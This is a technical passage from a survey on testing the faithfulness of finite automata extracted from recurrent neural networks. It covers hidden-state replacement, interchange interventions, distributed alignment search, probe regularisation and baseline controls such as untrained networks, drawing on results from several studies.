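In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network with 12 hidden units to predict the next letter in sequences where the word ABCD appeared among other letters. Starting just after an A, they replaced the hidden vector with its average for A, B or C and gave the network B, C or D, respectively, as its next input. Its prediction reliably changed to C, D or E, respectively.

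This test checks only one prediction, and it is weaker than it looks because the input changed along with the hidden vector. B is always followed by C in these sequences, so a network could predict C from B alone, without using its memory.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the hidden vector matters. Wu and colleagues trained a network on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then continued training it on the new word ABCDLMN. Whenever the network read D, they inserted the cluster centre for the point in JKLMN where the next letter is L. This network learned the new word better than one without the replacement, and replacing only the input did not help. But its weights were changing throughout, so the result does not show how a fixed network would continue from a representative.

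Averaging also works unusually well in their network because, in the equations they give, both the update and the scores for the next letter are affine. For any fixed suffix, the scores reached from a mean are therefore the mean of the scores reached from the original vectors. If every original vector gives C the highest score, the mean does too. An average of whole vectors from one state can therefore fail in this network only if the original vectors differ in which letter scores highest. This is not guaranteed in a network with tanh units or gates.

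*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) tests computed replacements for hidden vectors in a network that copies a sequence a given number of times and then stops. The researchers fitted an affine transformation from hidden vectors under one count to the corresponding vectors under an adjacent count, then applied it to new sequences at the boundary between two copies. They scored the copied symbols and the stopping point over every complete run. The transformation left the symbols before the stop unchanged. Each vector has its own replacement, so this doesn't test one representative per state, but scoring complete runs would work equally well if the replacement were each state's mean vector.

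### Quantised bottlenecks in game-playing networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, performed replacement at every step with a learned code. Their quantised bottleneck has an encoder that turns a hidden vector $h$ into a list of values, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder that rebuilds a hidden vector:

$$b(h) = D(\text{quantize}(E(h))).$$

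They trained the bottleneck on hidden vectors from a trained network and inserted it into the recurrent loop, so the network continued from the rebuilt vector at every step. For games, they put a similar bottleneck on the features extracted from each screen image. They could then train the modified network further to match the original's action probabilities.

On the Tomita languages, the modified network classified all 100 test strings correctly or matched the original network's 99% accuracy in 12 of 14 cases, without further training. The extracted machines had between 13 and 518 states, and minimisation reduced most of them to the known minimal DFA.

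The Atari results vary much more. The ranges below cover four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original network | Bottlenecks inserted | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 |

For a faithfulness test, the scores right after insertion matter most, because further training changes the network that the machine is supposed to explain. By that standard, the representatives failed badly in Breakout and Space Invaders. A bottleneck can have a low average error and still rebuild a few crucial vectors badly. Koul and colleagues traced the loss in score that remained after further training to rare situations. In Breakout, for instance, the player must press a button after clearing the first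 board, but the modified network didn't press it and the game timed out.

The fault may also lie in the bottleneck for the images. In one synthetic task, the network scored 98% with both bottlenecks inserted but got a perfect score with either one alone, so the loss came from their combined errors. Leaving the inputs unchanged would test the hidden vectors alone.

One Breakout network used 1,898 codes, which minimisation merged into eight states. The experiment tested one rebuilt vector per code, so it did not test whether a single vector could represent each of the eight states. To test that, the researcher would have to pick one vector per merged group and run the network again.

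In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) re-examined this approach on seven deterministic Atari games. They found that minimisation merged situations that looked different to a person, so they worked with the larger, unminimised machines. They then removed branches where the machine's next state depended on the image, keeping a removal if the score did not fall too far. In all seven games they could remove every branch without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions. In Breakout, the discretised machine and the pruned one both scored 404. These comparisons begin after discretisation, so they do not measure what was lost in discretising the original network.

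A game score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because if a fixed list of actions earns the full score, the memory only has to keep track of time. A discretised network can then do well without preserving how the original responds to new images. In randomised versions of the games, Danesh and colleagues found that different episodes mostly used different codes, so no small set of reusable states appeared. Either the bottleneck was inadequate or the network was storing many separate action sequences.

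### Networks trained with representatives

Another approach is to train the network with its representatives in place. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, gave a network $k$ learned vectors $s_1,\dots,s_k$, called centroids. After each ordinary update, which produces a vector $u_t$, the network computes a weight for each centroid and replaces $u_t$ with their weighted mixture:

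$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t\cdot s_j/\tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ falls, the mixture approaches a single centroid. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert prove that as $\tau$ approaches 0, the network's transitions become those of a DFA, provided no other memory bypasses the replacement. They tested GRUs with 50 centroids on Tomita languages 1 to 4 and 7, the five on which an ordinary GRU had reached perfect training accuracy within an hour. They recovered the correct minimal DFA for each language, even though they used $\tau = 1$ rather than a value near 0.

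Replacing an LSTM's hidden vectors with centroids can leave information in its cell state. One state-regularised LSTM trained on balanced parentheses used two main hidden states, for accept and reject, but stored the nesting depth in its cell values, which the centroids did not replace. A two-state machine would have described the regularised hidden states but omitted the nesting depth.

On practical tasks, mixtures also did better than choosing a single centroid. The best LSTM had an error rate of 9.2% on film reviews with mixtures, but 11.1% and 11.0% with two methods that approximate a single choice. When the network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, the error rate was 0.8% with mixtures, and 4.1% and 6.7% with the other two methods. The weights in a mixture can contain information that the name of the nearest centroid does not, so a mixture is one representative per state only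 if nearly all the weight is on one centroid.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, study networks whose hidden vector $h_t$ has one coordinate per state, with non-negative coordinates that add up to 1. The representative $e_q$ has a 1 in the coordinate for state $q$ and 0 elsewhere. They measure the error of replacing $h_t$ with $e_q$ by the distance $\|h_t-e_q\|_1$, which they call leakage, and prove that the network and the extracted machine behave identically if leakage stays below a fixed limit throughout every run.

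Nearly perfect transitions are not enough to establish this. Suppose each step moves one ten-millionth of the correct state's weight to wrong states, and none of it returns. After 15 million steps, about 78% of the weight would be in the wrong place. Papazov and colleagues' longest binary multiplications took roughly that many steps, and several of their networks carried them out without error. Leakage evidently did not build up like this in those runs, but the researchers stress that finite tests cannot prove it never will.

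### Controllers extracted from recurrent policies

In some planning problems, an agent sees only part of its situation and needs memory to act well. Recent work on these problems extracts finite-state controllers from recurrent policies because researchers can calculate a controller's expected cost exactly, but can only estimate a recurrent policy's expected cost by simulation (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024, *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*).

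In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a second network to imitate the recurrent policy's actions. The second network's memory has a fixed number of nodes, each with a representative like $e_q$. To build the controller, they feed this network every combination of a node and an observation and record the resulting action and next-node probabilities. This gives a transition table like $\delta_r$, except that the transitions can be random.

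On seven planning problems, controllers with three memory nodes came close to the recurrent policies. They scored 0.84 to the recurrent policy's 0.85 on a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, and 0.58 to its 0.61 on a drone problem with 520,000 states. On a harder task, where one policy had to work in many versions of an environment, the gap widened as the recurrent policy improved. When Hudák and colleagues trained the imitating network without the discrete memory, it matched the original policy, so the gap came from the limit on memory and not from a failure to learn from the examples.

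That control is worth copying in faithfulness tests because it separates the effect of discretising from the effect of training another network. But the three nodes belong to the imitating network, and the method never uses the original network's hidden vectors. To test whether the original policy could run on three vectors, a researcher would have to label its hidden vectors with the controller's nodes, choose a representative vector for each node, and insert these representatives into the original network at every step.

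## Intervening on part of the hidden state

Swapping the entire hidden vector reproduces a run that the network could have made on ordinary input. If the researcher copies only part of the donor's vector and keeps the rest of the recipient's, the result may be a vector that no input string produces, and the researcher must run the network from it to see how it continues. Partial swaps therefore let researchers test which directions of the hidden vector carry the machine's state and whether everything else can vary without affecting the outputs, neither of which they can test with input-output queries.

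### Two copies of parity

In the earlier network that stores parity twice, a probe can read the state from $a$, but the outputs depend only on $c$. Both numbers are 1 for Even and −1 for Odd. Each 1 in the input flips both signs, and the network accepts when $c$ is positive. Copying only $a$ from a donor into a recipient of the opposite parity sets $(a, c)$ to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no string leads to either vector. The outputs still follow the recipient, whereas copying only $c$ makes them follow the donor.

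The part that carries the state need not be a single stored number. In general, the researcher chooses $k$ directions at right angles to each other. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto them. A partial swap from donor prefix $u$ into recipient prefix $v$ gives

$$\tilde h = P h_u + (I-P)\,h_v.$$

If the $k$ directions carry the whole state, the network should continue from $\tilde h$ as the machine does from $\varphi(h_u)$. $\tilde h$ is also the donor's vector with everything outside the $k$ directions replaced, so the same swaps test whether the network still matches the machine when the rest varies, at least over the values it takes in real runs.

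A successful swap does not show that the network uses everything the researcher copied. When $k$ equals the full size of the vector, the swap does not show where in the vector the state is stored. A single direction can also be mostly unused. In the two-copy network, take the direction at 30° to the $a$ axis, where $a$ has three quarters of the squared weight. Copying an Even donor's component along it into the Odd vector (−1, −1) gives about (1.37, 0.37). Since $c$ is now positive, the network behaves as if in Even on every continuation, although most of the change was to $a$, the copy it never reads. To find such unused parts, the researcher has to swap smaller pieces separately.

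### Causal abstraction and its usual score

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model is a faithful summary of a complicated one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as follows. Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the simpler model and $\tau$ a rule that translates the network's values into the model's. Then $M$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some internal values $I$ to $i$,

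$$\tau\big(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = M_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

The left side is the result of intervening on the network and then translating the outcome, while the right side is the result of translating first and then intervening on the model. For an extracted machine, $\tau$ applies the state map to the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the state, and leaves the input symbols and output labels unchanged.

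Nobody can try every intervention, and trained networks seldom satisfy the condition exactly. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the model's. For a partial swap followed by a suffix $w$, this is

$$\text{IIA} = P\big[g(\hat f(\tilde h,w)) = \lambda(\hat\delta(\varphi(h_u),w))\big].$$

A stricter version requires a match after every symbol of $w$. In both versions, the score depends on how the researcher pairs donors with recipients. If the donor and recipient have the same state in half the pairs in the parity example, copying the unused number $a$ scores 50%, but it scores 0% on eligible pairs, whose predicted continuations differ.

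The score also depends on the choice of directions. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that correctly decides whether two inputs are both true. It codes true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get two hidden numbers, and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. On the input (false, true), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first hidden number stored the first input, as a researcher might suppose, then replacing −0.34 with 0.60, its value on (true, true), would change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back by 20°, its coordinates are the two inputs and every such swap works, which shows that the first swap failed because of the choice of coordinates and not because the hypothesis about the algorithm was wrong.

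### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by training. Applied to an extracted machine, it works like this:

1. Freeze the network, the machine and the state map. Choose $k$, and start with a random rotation matrix $Q$.
2. Run the network on a donor prefix $u$ and a recipient prefix $v$, and compute the rotated vectors $Qh_u$ and $Qh_v$.
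3. Copy the first $k$ coordinates of $Qh_u$ into $Qh_v$, and rotate the result back with $Q^{-1}$.
4. Let the network continue from this vector, and let the machine continue from the state it should now be in.
5. Measure how far the network's outputs are from the machine's, and adjust $Q$ slightly to reduce the difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with many pairs, then compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

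The method changes only $Q$, so the network cannot learn anything from it. However, it searches a large space of possible directions and could find one that works only by chance, so the last step needs fresh pairs.

Training does not choose $k$, so researchers try several values. A high score with a small $k$ is much better evidence than the same score with a large one. The mean vectors of an $n$-state machine's states differ along at most $n-1$ directions, so $k = n-1$ is a reasonable first choice, although a network may need more.

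Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a feed-forward network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. The IIA reached 100% with a learned rotation on the swaps used in training, while no alignment with groups of individual neurons scored above 73%.

To find out what the successful directions contained, they then learned a second rotation inside the first. For the object pairs, they could not separate out the identity of an object, so the network had stored only whether the two objects matched. They also tested BERT, a transformer language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set of directions passed perfectly as a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But it split almost perfectly into two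 parts that each identified one of the words, so BERT had stored the two words' identities, from which later layers could work out the relation.

Something similar could happen with an extracted machine. A network that recognizes strings without 000 might store its last two symbols and a flag for "dead" without ever combining them into one of the four states. Copying the symbols and the flag together would still pass every test of the four-state machine. A second search inside the chosen directions would reveal the separate symbols.

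### Networks that count

If a state has several components, swapping part of the hidden state can test whether the network stores them separately. Grant and colleagues did this for GRUs and LSTMs on a counting task. The network reads 1 to 20 object symbols and a trigger symbol, then must produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. Because the count is at most 20, a finite machine with roughly 40 states could do the task. The researchers compared the networks with short programs they had written themselves, not with an extracted machine.

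The Up-Down program has a Count variable, which rises with each object and falls with each response, and a Phase variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. The Up-Up program counts objects and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

Suppose the recipient has read five objects, and the donor has passed the trigger and has two responses left. Copying only Count should leave the recipient in the object phase with a count of two. If the trigger comes next, the network should produce two responses. A complete swap could not test this because it would also copy Phase.

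Grant and colleagues used 10,000 swaps to learn each rotation and separate swaps to test it. They counted a swap as successful only if the network got every remaining response symbol and the end symbol right. They also tried a general linear map, whose axes need not be at right angles. The table summarises the results for GRUs, all of which solved the task itself with more than 99% accuracy.

| Task variant | Rotation | General linear map |
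|---|---|---|
| Objects and responses have different symbols | Up-Down fits best | Both programs fit well |
| Objects and responses share one symbol | Neither program fits well | Both programs score above 95% |

Up-Down was also the best fit for the LSTMs trained with different symbols. The small difference between using different symbols and a shared symbol had a large effect on the GRUs. With different symbols, the hidden vectors moved along a line while the network read objects and back along a parallel line while it responded, consistent with Up-Down. With a shared symbol, they jumped to the start of the parallel line and moved in the same direction as before, at a speed that depended on the number of objects. The researchers wrote another program to resemble this pattern more closely, but it still scored only 58.1% with a rotation.

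A made-up example shows why a linear map can succeed where a rotation fails. Suppose a network stores the number of objects, $d$, and the number of responses, $r$, on two perpendicular axes. After five objects and no responses, $d=5$ and $r=0$. A rotation that isolates the count $d-r$ leaves $d+r$ as the other coordinate. Setting the count to 2 while holding $d+r$ at 5 gives $d=3.5$ and $r=1.5$, values that never occur in a normal run. A linear map, whose axes need not be perpendicular, can instead hold $r$ at 0 and set $d$ to 2, which is an ordinary state.

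This flexibility makes it harder to tell programs apart. Up-Down's Count is the difference between Up-Up's two counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other, and high scores for both do not show which program the network follows. But linear maps fit another program less well, reaching only 72.2% on the GRUs with different symbols and 89.4% on those with a shared one.

The experiments also show that individual neurons can be misleading. In an LSTM with 20 units, two neurons followed the count closely, but copying both transferred the count in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors had no consistent pattern. In an LSTM of the same size, a linear map that copied a single direction transferred the count in 82.6% of trials.

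Even in the best cases, swaps worked less often when the counts were large or far apart. A finite machine defines no distance between its states, so an average IIA can hide that some state pairs fail much more often than others. The score for each pair is therefore worth reporting.

### Editing a decoded direction

A researcher can also take a direction from a probe, instead of learning it from swaps, and push the hidden vector along that direction. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this on GRU agents that partly control a hidden automaton. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the automaton's state, and it earns a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

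Allchin edits the agent's activation along the direction that a linear probe associates with a change of state, then checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one the automaton's transitions predict. Because any large enough edit might change the action, Allchin compares the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

In seven agents whose training included an extra prediction task meant to teach them the state, the edit produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. These agents evidently use something along the decoded direction. Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. On the task of ending with the string 101, five training runs had rates of 4% to 47%, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. Three runs were clearly better than random, but two were not, even though the state is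 easy to decode on this task. The test checks only one action after each edit, so it is weaker than a comparison of whole continuations.

An edit is informative only if the agent represents the state, and Allchin finds that many agents don't. For 153 randomly generated automata, a GRU trained directly on the states could represent them, but reward-trained agents often did not. For 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others, the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Permutation automata, in which errors persist, thus also seem to be the hardest for reward-trained agents to learn, possibly because later random symbols hide the effect of an early action on the final reward.

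An agent can earn poor reward whether or not a probe can decode the state it needs to track. On the "ending with 1000" task, agents earned only 41% of the best possible reward, although the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common state. On a barcode checksum task, the reward was also poor, but the probe barely beat that baseline. Editing the hidden state along a decoded direction makes sense for agents on the first task, but on the second there is hardly any decoded state to edit.

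### Probes that find the wrong direction

When an edit along a probe's direction fails, the network may not use the state, or the probe may have found a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the second problem arises. They study probes that predict a numerical target by linear regression. Split the activations into their principal components, which are directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The weight that the probe gives to one such direction is

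$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2+\eta/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $n$ is the number of samples and $\eta$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In ordinary regression $\eta=0$, so dividing by a tiny variance can turn a trivial covariance into a huge weight.

For example, suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. Regularisation with $\eta/n=0.01$ changes the weights to about 0.50 and 0.10, so the probe points mostly along the first. If the small covariance is an accident of sampling, or reflects information the network stores but never uses, the unregularised probe will decode well,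 but editing the hidden state along it will have almost no effect.

Emneby and colleagues observed this in two transformers. One is a small model that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The other is the language model Llama-2-7B, in which they looked for a direction that encodes a person's birth year. They compared an ordinary probe, a regularised one and DAS.

| Direction found by | Small model: decoding error | Small model: intervention error | Llama: decoding error | Llama: intervention error |
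|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularised regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Ordinary regression had the best decoding accuracy but gave the worst interventions. On Llama, its intervention error was the same as with no intervention. In the small model, its directions were nearly at right angles to those found by DAS, whereas the regularised probe's were within 29° of them. Too much regularisation made the interventions worse again, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the regularisation strength by how well interventions work. That is sensible, but the interventions used for this choice become training data, so the final test needs new ones. Emneby and colleagues fitted and evaluated their probes on the same data.

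The formula applies to any linear regression, including one on an RNN's hidden vectors. It may matter a lot for hidden vectors, because a network that pulls vectors of the same state together leaves very little variance in many directions. The regression can go wrong even without sampling noise. The small model's data already included every possible sequence up to length 8, weighted by its probability, so more samples would not have helped. The formula does not directly cover classifiers that predict a state's name, such as Allchin's probe, but regularising those and checking their directions against DAS would be an easy precaution.

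### Keeping a few dimensions and randomising the rest

Partial swaps fill the remaining directions with values from another run, while a harsher test fills them with random numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, ran this harsher test on a GRU agent that moves through mazes and sees only the nine squares around it. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its hidden vector, so it can improve on later attempts. After enough attempts, the hidden vector repeats a regular loop.

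An agent starting with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When the researchers gave it a hidden vector from a run that had already settled, it took about 50. To locate the part of that vector responsible for the improvement, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in the hidden vectors that correlate most strongly with a description of the agent's route.

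| Hidden vector at the start | Typical steps to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Copied from a settled run | 50 |
| Copied, all but the top correlated dimensions randomised | 50 |
| Copied, only the top correlated dimensions randomised | 250 |

The last two rows are most useful together. Randomising the top dimensions did damage, but this could have happened because it pushed the network into an unusual state. Randomising the other dimensions, which made up most of the vector, did no harm, which counts against that explanation. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all the information needed for navigation lies in the top dimensions.

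Time to settle is a coarse score, however, because an agent could choose different actions after the change and still settle in about 50 steps. The experiment therefore does not show that the other dimensions have no effect on behaviour. For an extracted machine, the same test should compare every output in the continuation with the machine's prediction. Because the network has never produced the random values, a pass with them is stronger evidence than a pass with values from other runs, but a failure is harder to interpret.

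### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

DAS uses rotations, and Grant and colleagues extended it to other linear maps. A network might store its state in a more complicated way, which suggests allowing non-linear maps too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, the test loses its value. For almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

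1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings can.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is especially important because, if every input leaves its own hidden vector, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect identify the input and calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. The map can also ensure that each mixed vector is converted into one that gives the required output. The match then depends on computation in the map that the network may never perform.

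Sutter and colleagues also used invertible neural networks as maps that they could train in practice. When they repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps. They then used a task in which a language model reads that one of two people gave something away and must name the recipient. Non-linear maps reached a perfect or nearly perfect IIA even on untrained models, which cannot do the task.

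The theorem concerns algorithms that solve the task but differ in their internal steps, such as Up-Down and Up-Up, so it does not help an extracted machine that gives the wrong outputs. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. In their experiments, the learned maps generalised to new sentences when the names were familiar, but failed when the names had not appeared in training. This suggests that researchers can rule out many maps that merely memorise by testing them on new prefixes, new suffixes and longer strings.

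The other obvious defence is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiment, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's ordinary accuracy, a sign that the map may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps can also miss real structure, and Sutter and colleagues cite 2024 work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

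Recurrent networks add a further constraint, because a state map has to be the same at every step. The theorem allows a different map for every layer, so if each step of an RNN counts as a layer, it allows a different map for every position in the string. It does not guarantee that a single map works at every position.

The second constraint is that a network that works as a finite machine should eventually forget the differences between equivalent histories and give them the same hidden vector, which contradicts the assumption that different inputs never share one. The one-number parity network does this, so even a flexible map cannot make it fit the four-state machine that also tracks the last symbol. Trained networks usually leave small differences between such vectors, and a flexible map could magnify them. Adding noise to the hidden vectors before applying the map would expose this,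 provided the noise is large enough to hide those differences but too small to change the network's own outputs.

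## Controls and sample sizes

A network can pass a swap or replacement test for reasons unrelated to the extracted machine. The code may have a bug, any large change to the hidden vector may have the same effect, or the network may remember only the last few symbols. Six controls address the most common of these reasons.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-back | Writes a hidden vector back into its own run, where nothing should change | The replacement code itself alters the run |
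| Random change of equal size | Moves the hidden vector just as far in a random direction | Any change of that size has the same effect |
| Wrong state's representative | Inserts another state's representative but scores against the original target | Any typical vector moves the outputs towards the target |
| Shuffled state labels | Reassigns the state labels among the hidden vectors at random | The score only reflects how common each state is |
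| Recent-symbols baseline | Predicts the outputs from the last few input symbols | A short memory explains the result |
| Untrained network | Repeats the extraction and the test on the same design with random weights | The structure was there before training |

Copy-back is the easiest control to run. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which copied hidden states between models that answer questions about short stories, found that copying each state back into its own run reproduced every answer score exactly. A program that never replaces anything would also pass this test, so copy-back is useful only alongside a swap that inserts a different state and does change the outputs.

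Allchin's random edits are an equal-size control. This control is fairly lenient because moving in a random direction usually gives a vector the network never produces, whereas a swap inserts a real one. Inserting the wrong state's representative is a stricter control, because that vector is as typical as the right one and differs mainly in the state it represents.

### Structure that exists before training

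The case for controls is almost as old as extraction. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* describes a point moving around a circle at constant speed. If an observer repeatedly records whether the point is on the left or the right, the sequences from all possible speeds form a language of one class. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the language belongs to a more complex class, although the motion is the same. The description depends partly on how the observer divides the space, just as an extracted automaton depends partly on how many clusters the researcher chooses.

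Untrained networks raise a more specific problem because their hidden vectors tend to group by recent symbols before any learning. RNNs usually start training with small random weights, and Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that small weights and a squashing function such as tanh make each update a contraction, so reading the same symbol multiplies the distance between any two hidden vectors by at most some constant $C < 1$. If two histories end in the same $r$ symbols, their hidden vectors are therefore at most $C^r D$ apart, where $D$ is the largest possible distance between hidden vectors.

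In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková tested how well these groups predict the next symbol. They clustered the hidden vectors of trained and untrained networks and predicted from the cluster alone. For comparison, they used a Markov model that predicts from recent symbols, with a longer history where that helps. One dataset recorded changes in the intensity of a laser. The other was a language of nested pairs, in which each 1 is closed by a later 3 and each 2 by a later 4. The scores below are the average surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for uniform guessing.

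| Prediction from | Laser | Nested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recent symbols (Markov model) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of an untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters of a trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Most of the apparent structure on the laser data was present before training, but on the nested pairs training greatly improved the score, bringing it close to 0.477, the best any predictor could achieve. Tiňo and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a trained RNN with both baselines. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem in transformers, where automated scores for how interpretable a model's features are can look good even when the model has random weights.

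How much this matters depends on the machine. The state of the last-symbol machine should be easy to read from an untrained network. Parity should be harder to read, because an untrained network of this kind gives nearly the same vector to two histories that end in the same ten symbols, even when their parity differs.

A swap test can include the recent-symbols baseline with no extra work. Suppose the network's output depends only on the last $L$ symbols. Once the network has read $L$ symbols after a complete swap, those symbols all come from the suffix, so the donor no longer affects the output. If the donor still affects the output at that point, in the way the machine predicts, a memory of $L$ symbols cannot explain the result.

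### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which Abdullah X first posted in May 2026 and later revised, shows how much a control can change a conclusion. It studies small transformers, not RNNs, trained on sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process whose state can't be observed directly. At each step, state $i$ emits a visible symbol $v$ with probability $E_{iv}$, and the process then moves to state $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$. The symbols read so far determine the state of a DFA, but they only make some states of a hidden Markov model more likely than others. Perfect recovery of the states is therefore impossible, so a score is hard to interpret without controls.

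The study uses three versions of the process with the same transitions but different emissions. State 1 emits its most common symbol 78% of the time under "easy" observability, 45% under "medium" and 24% under "hard". There are six symbols, so under hard observability a symbol gives very little information about the state.

For each version, X trained five networks until their predictions were nearly optimal. X then used k-means to sort the activations from one layer into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and kept this mapping fixed. On new sequences, X counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true matrix $T$. The error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over the four states, where 0 is a perfect match.

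| Transition error | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Clusters of the last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |

In the easy column, the untrained network does almost as well as the trained one, and the difference of 0.006 is well within the variation between training runs. Under easy observability the symbols nearly identify the state, so activations that merely record recent symbols probably follow the transitions of the hidden process. The recovered transitions still describe how the trained network's activations move, but they are not evidence of anything it learned. With shuffled labels as the only control, the results would have suggested that training had organised the activations into four states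 with the right transitions. X added the untrained control only in the revision.

The medium version gives better evidence of learning, because training reduced the error in all five networks, by about 0.05 on average. Under hard observability, the trained network did no better than random labels.

K-means groups lists of symbols poorly, so the last row of the table understates how informative the four most recent symbols are. Their error there is larger than that of random labels. But when X used a linear probe to recover the ideal beliefs about the hidden state, the same four symbols did slightly better than the trained activations under easy observability and much better under the other two settings. A recent-symbols baseline is fair only if the researcher fits it well, for example by giving each short string of symbols its most common state.

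X also ran two causal tests. The swap test inserts an activation from another sequence and measures how much the network's prediction changes, again as a KL divergence. State forcing inserts a cluster's mean activation and measures how far the prediction is from the emission probabilities of the corresponding hidden state.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a same-state swap | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
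| Change after a different-state swap | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Gap between the two | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Error without forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Error after forcing the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Error after forcing a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

Under hard observability, forcing the right state cuts the error by 43% and forcing a wrong state cuts it by 42%, so it hardly matters which state's mean the researcher inserts. Without the wrong-state comparison, the 43% cut would look like an effect of the state. Under easy and medium observability, only forcing the right state reduces the error.

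The gaps are harder to compare across columns because the states in the hard version emit symbols with almost the same probabilities, so even a perfect change of state would alter the prediction very little. For example, the KL divergence between the emission probabilities of hidden states 1 and 2 is 2.5 in the easy version and 0.07 in the hard one. This divergence falls by a factor of about 36, while the swap gap falls by a factor of about 110. Much of the decline in the gap therefore comes from the task, and the rest from the network.

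The study reports no swaps or forcing on untrained networks. An untrained network has not learned the emission probabilities, so it would almost certainly fail the forcing test. The forcing results under easy observability therefore show that training added something, but training may only have fitted the output layer to groups of activations that were already there.

### Choosing the sequences and the pairs

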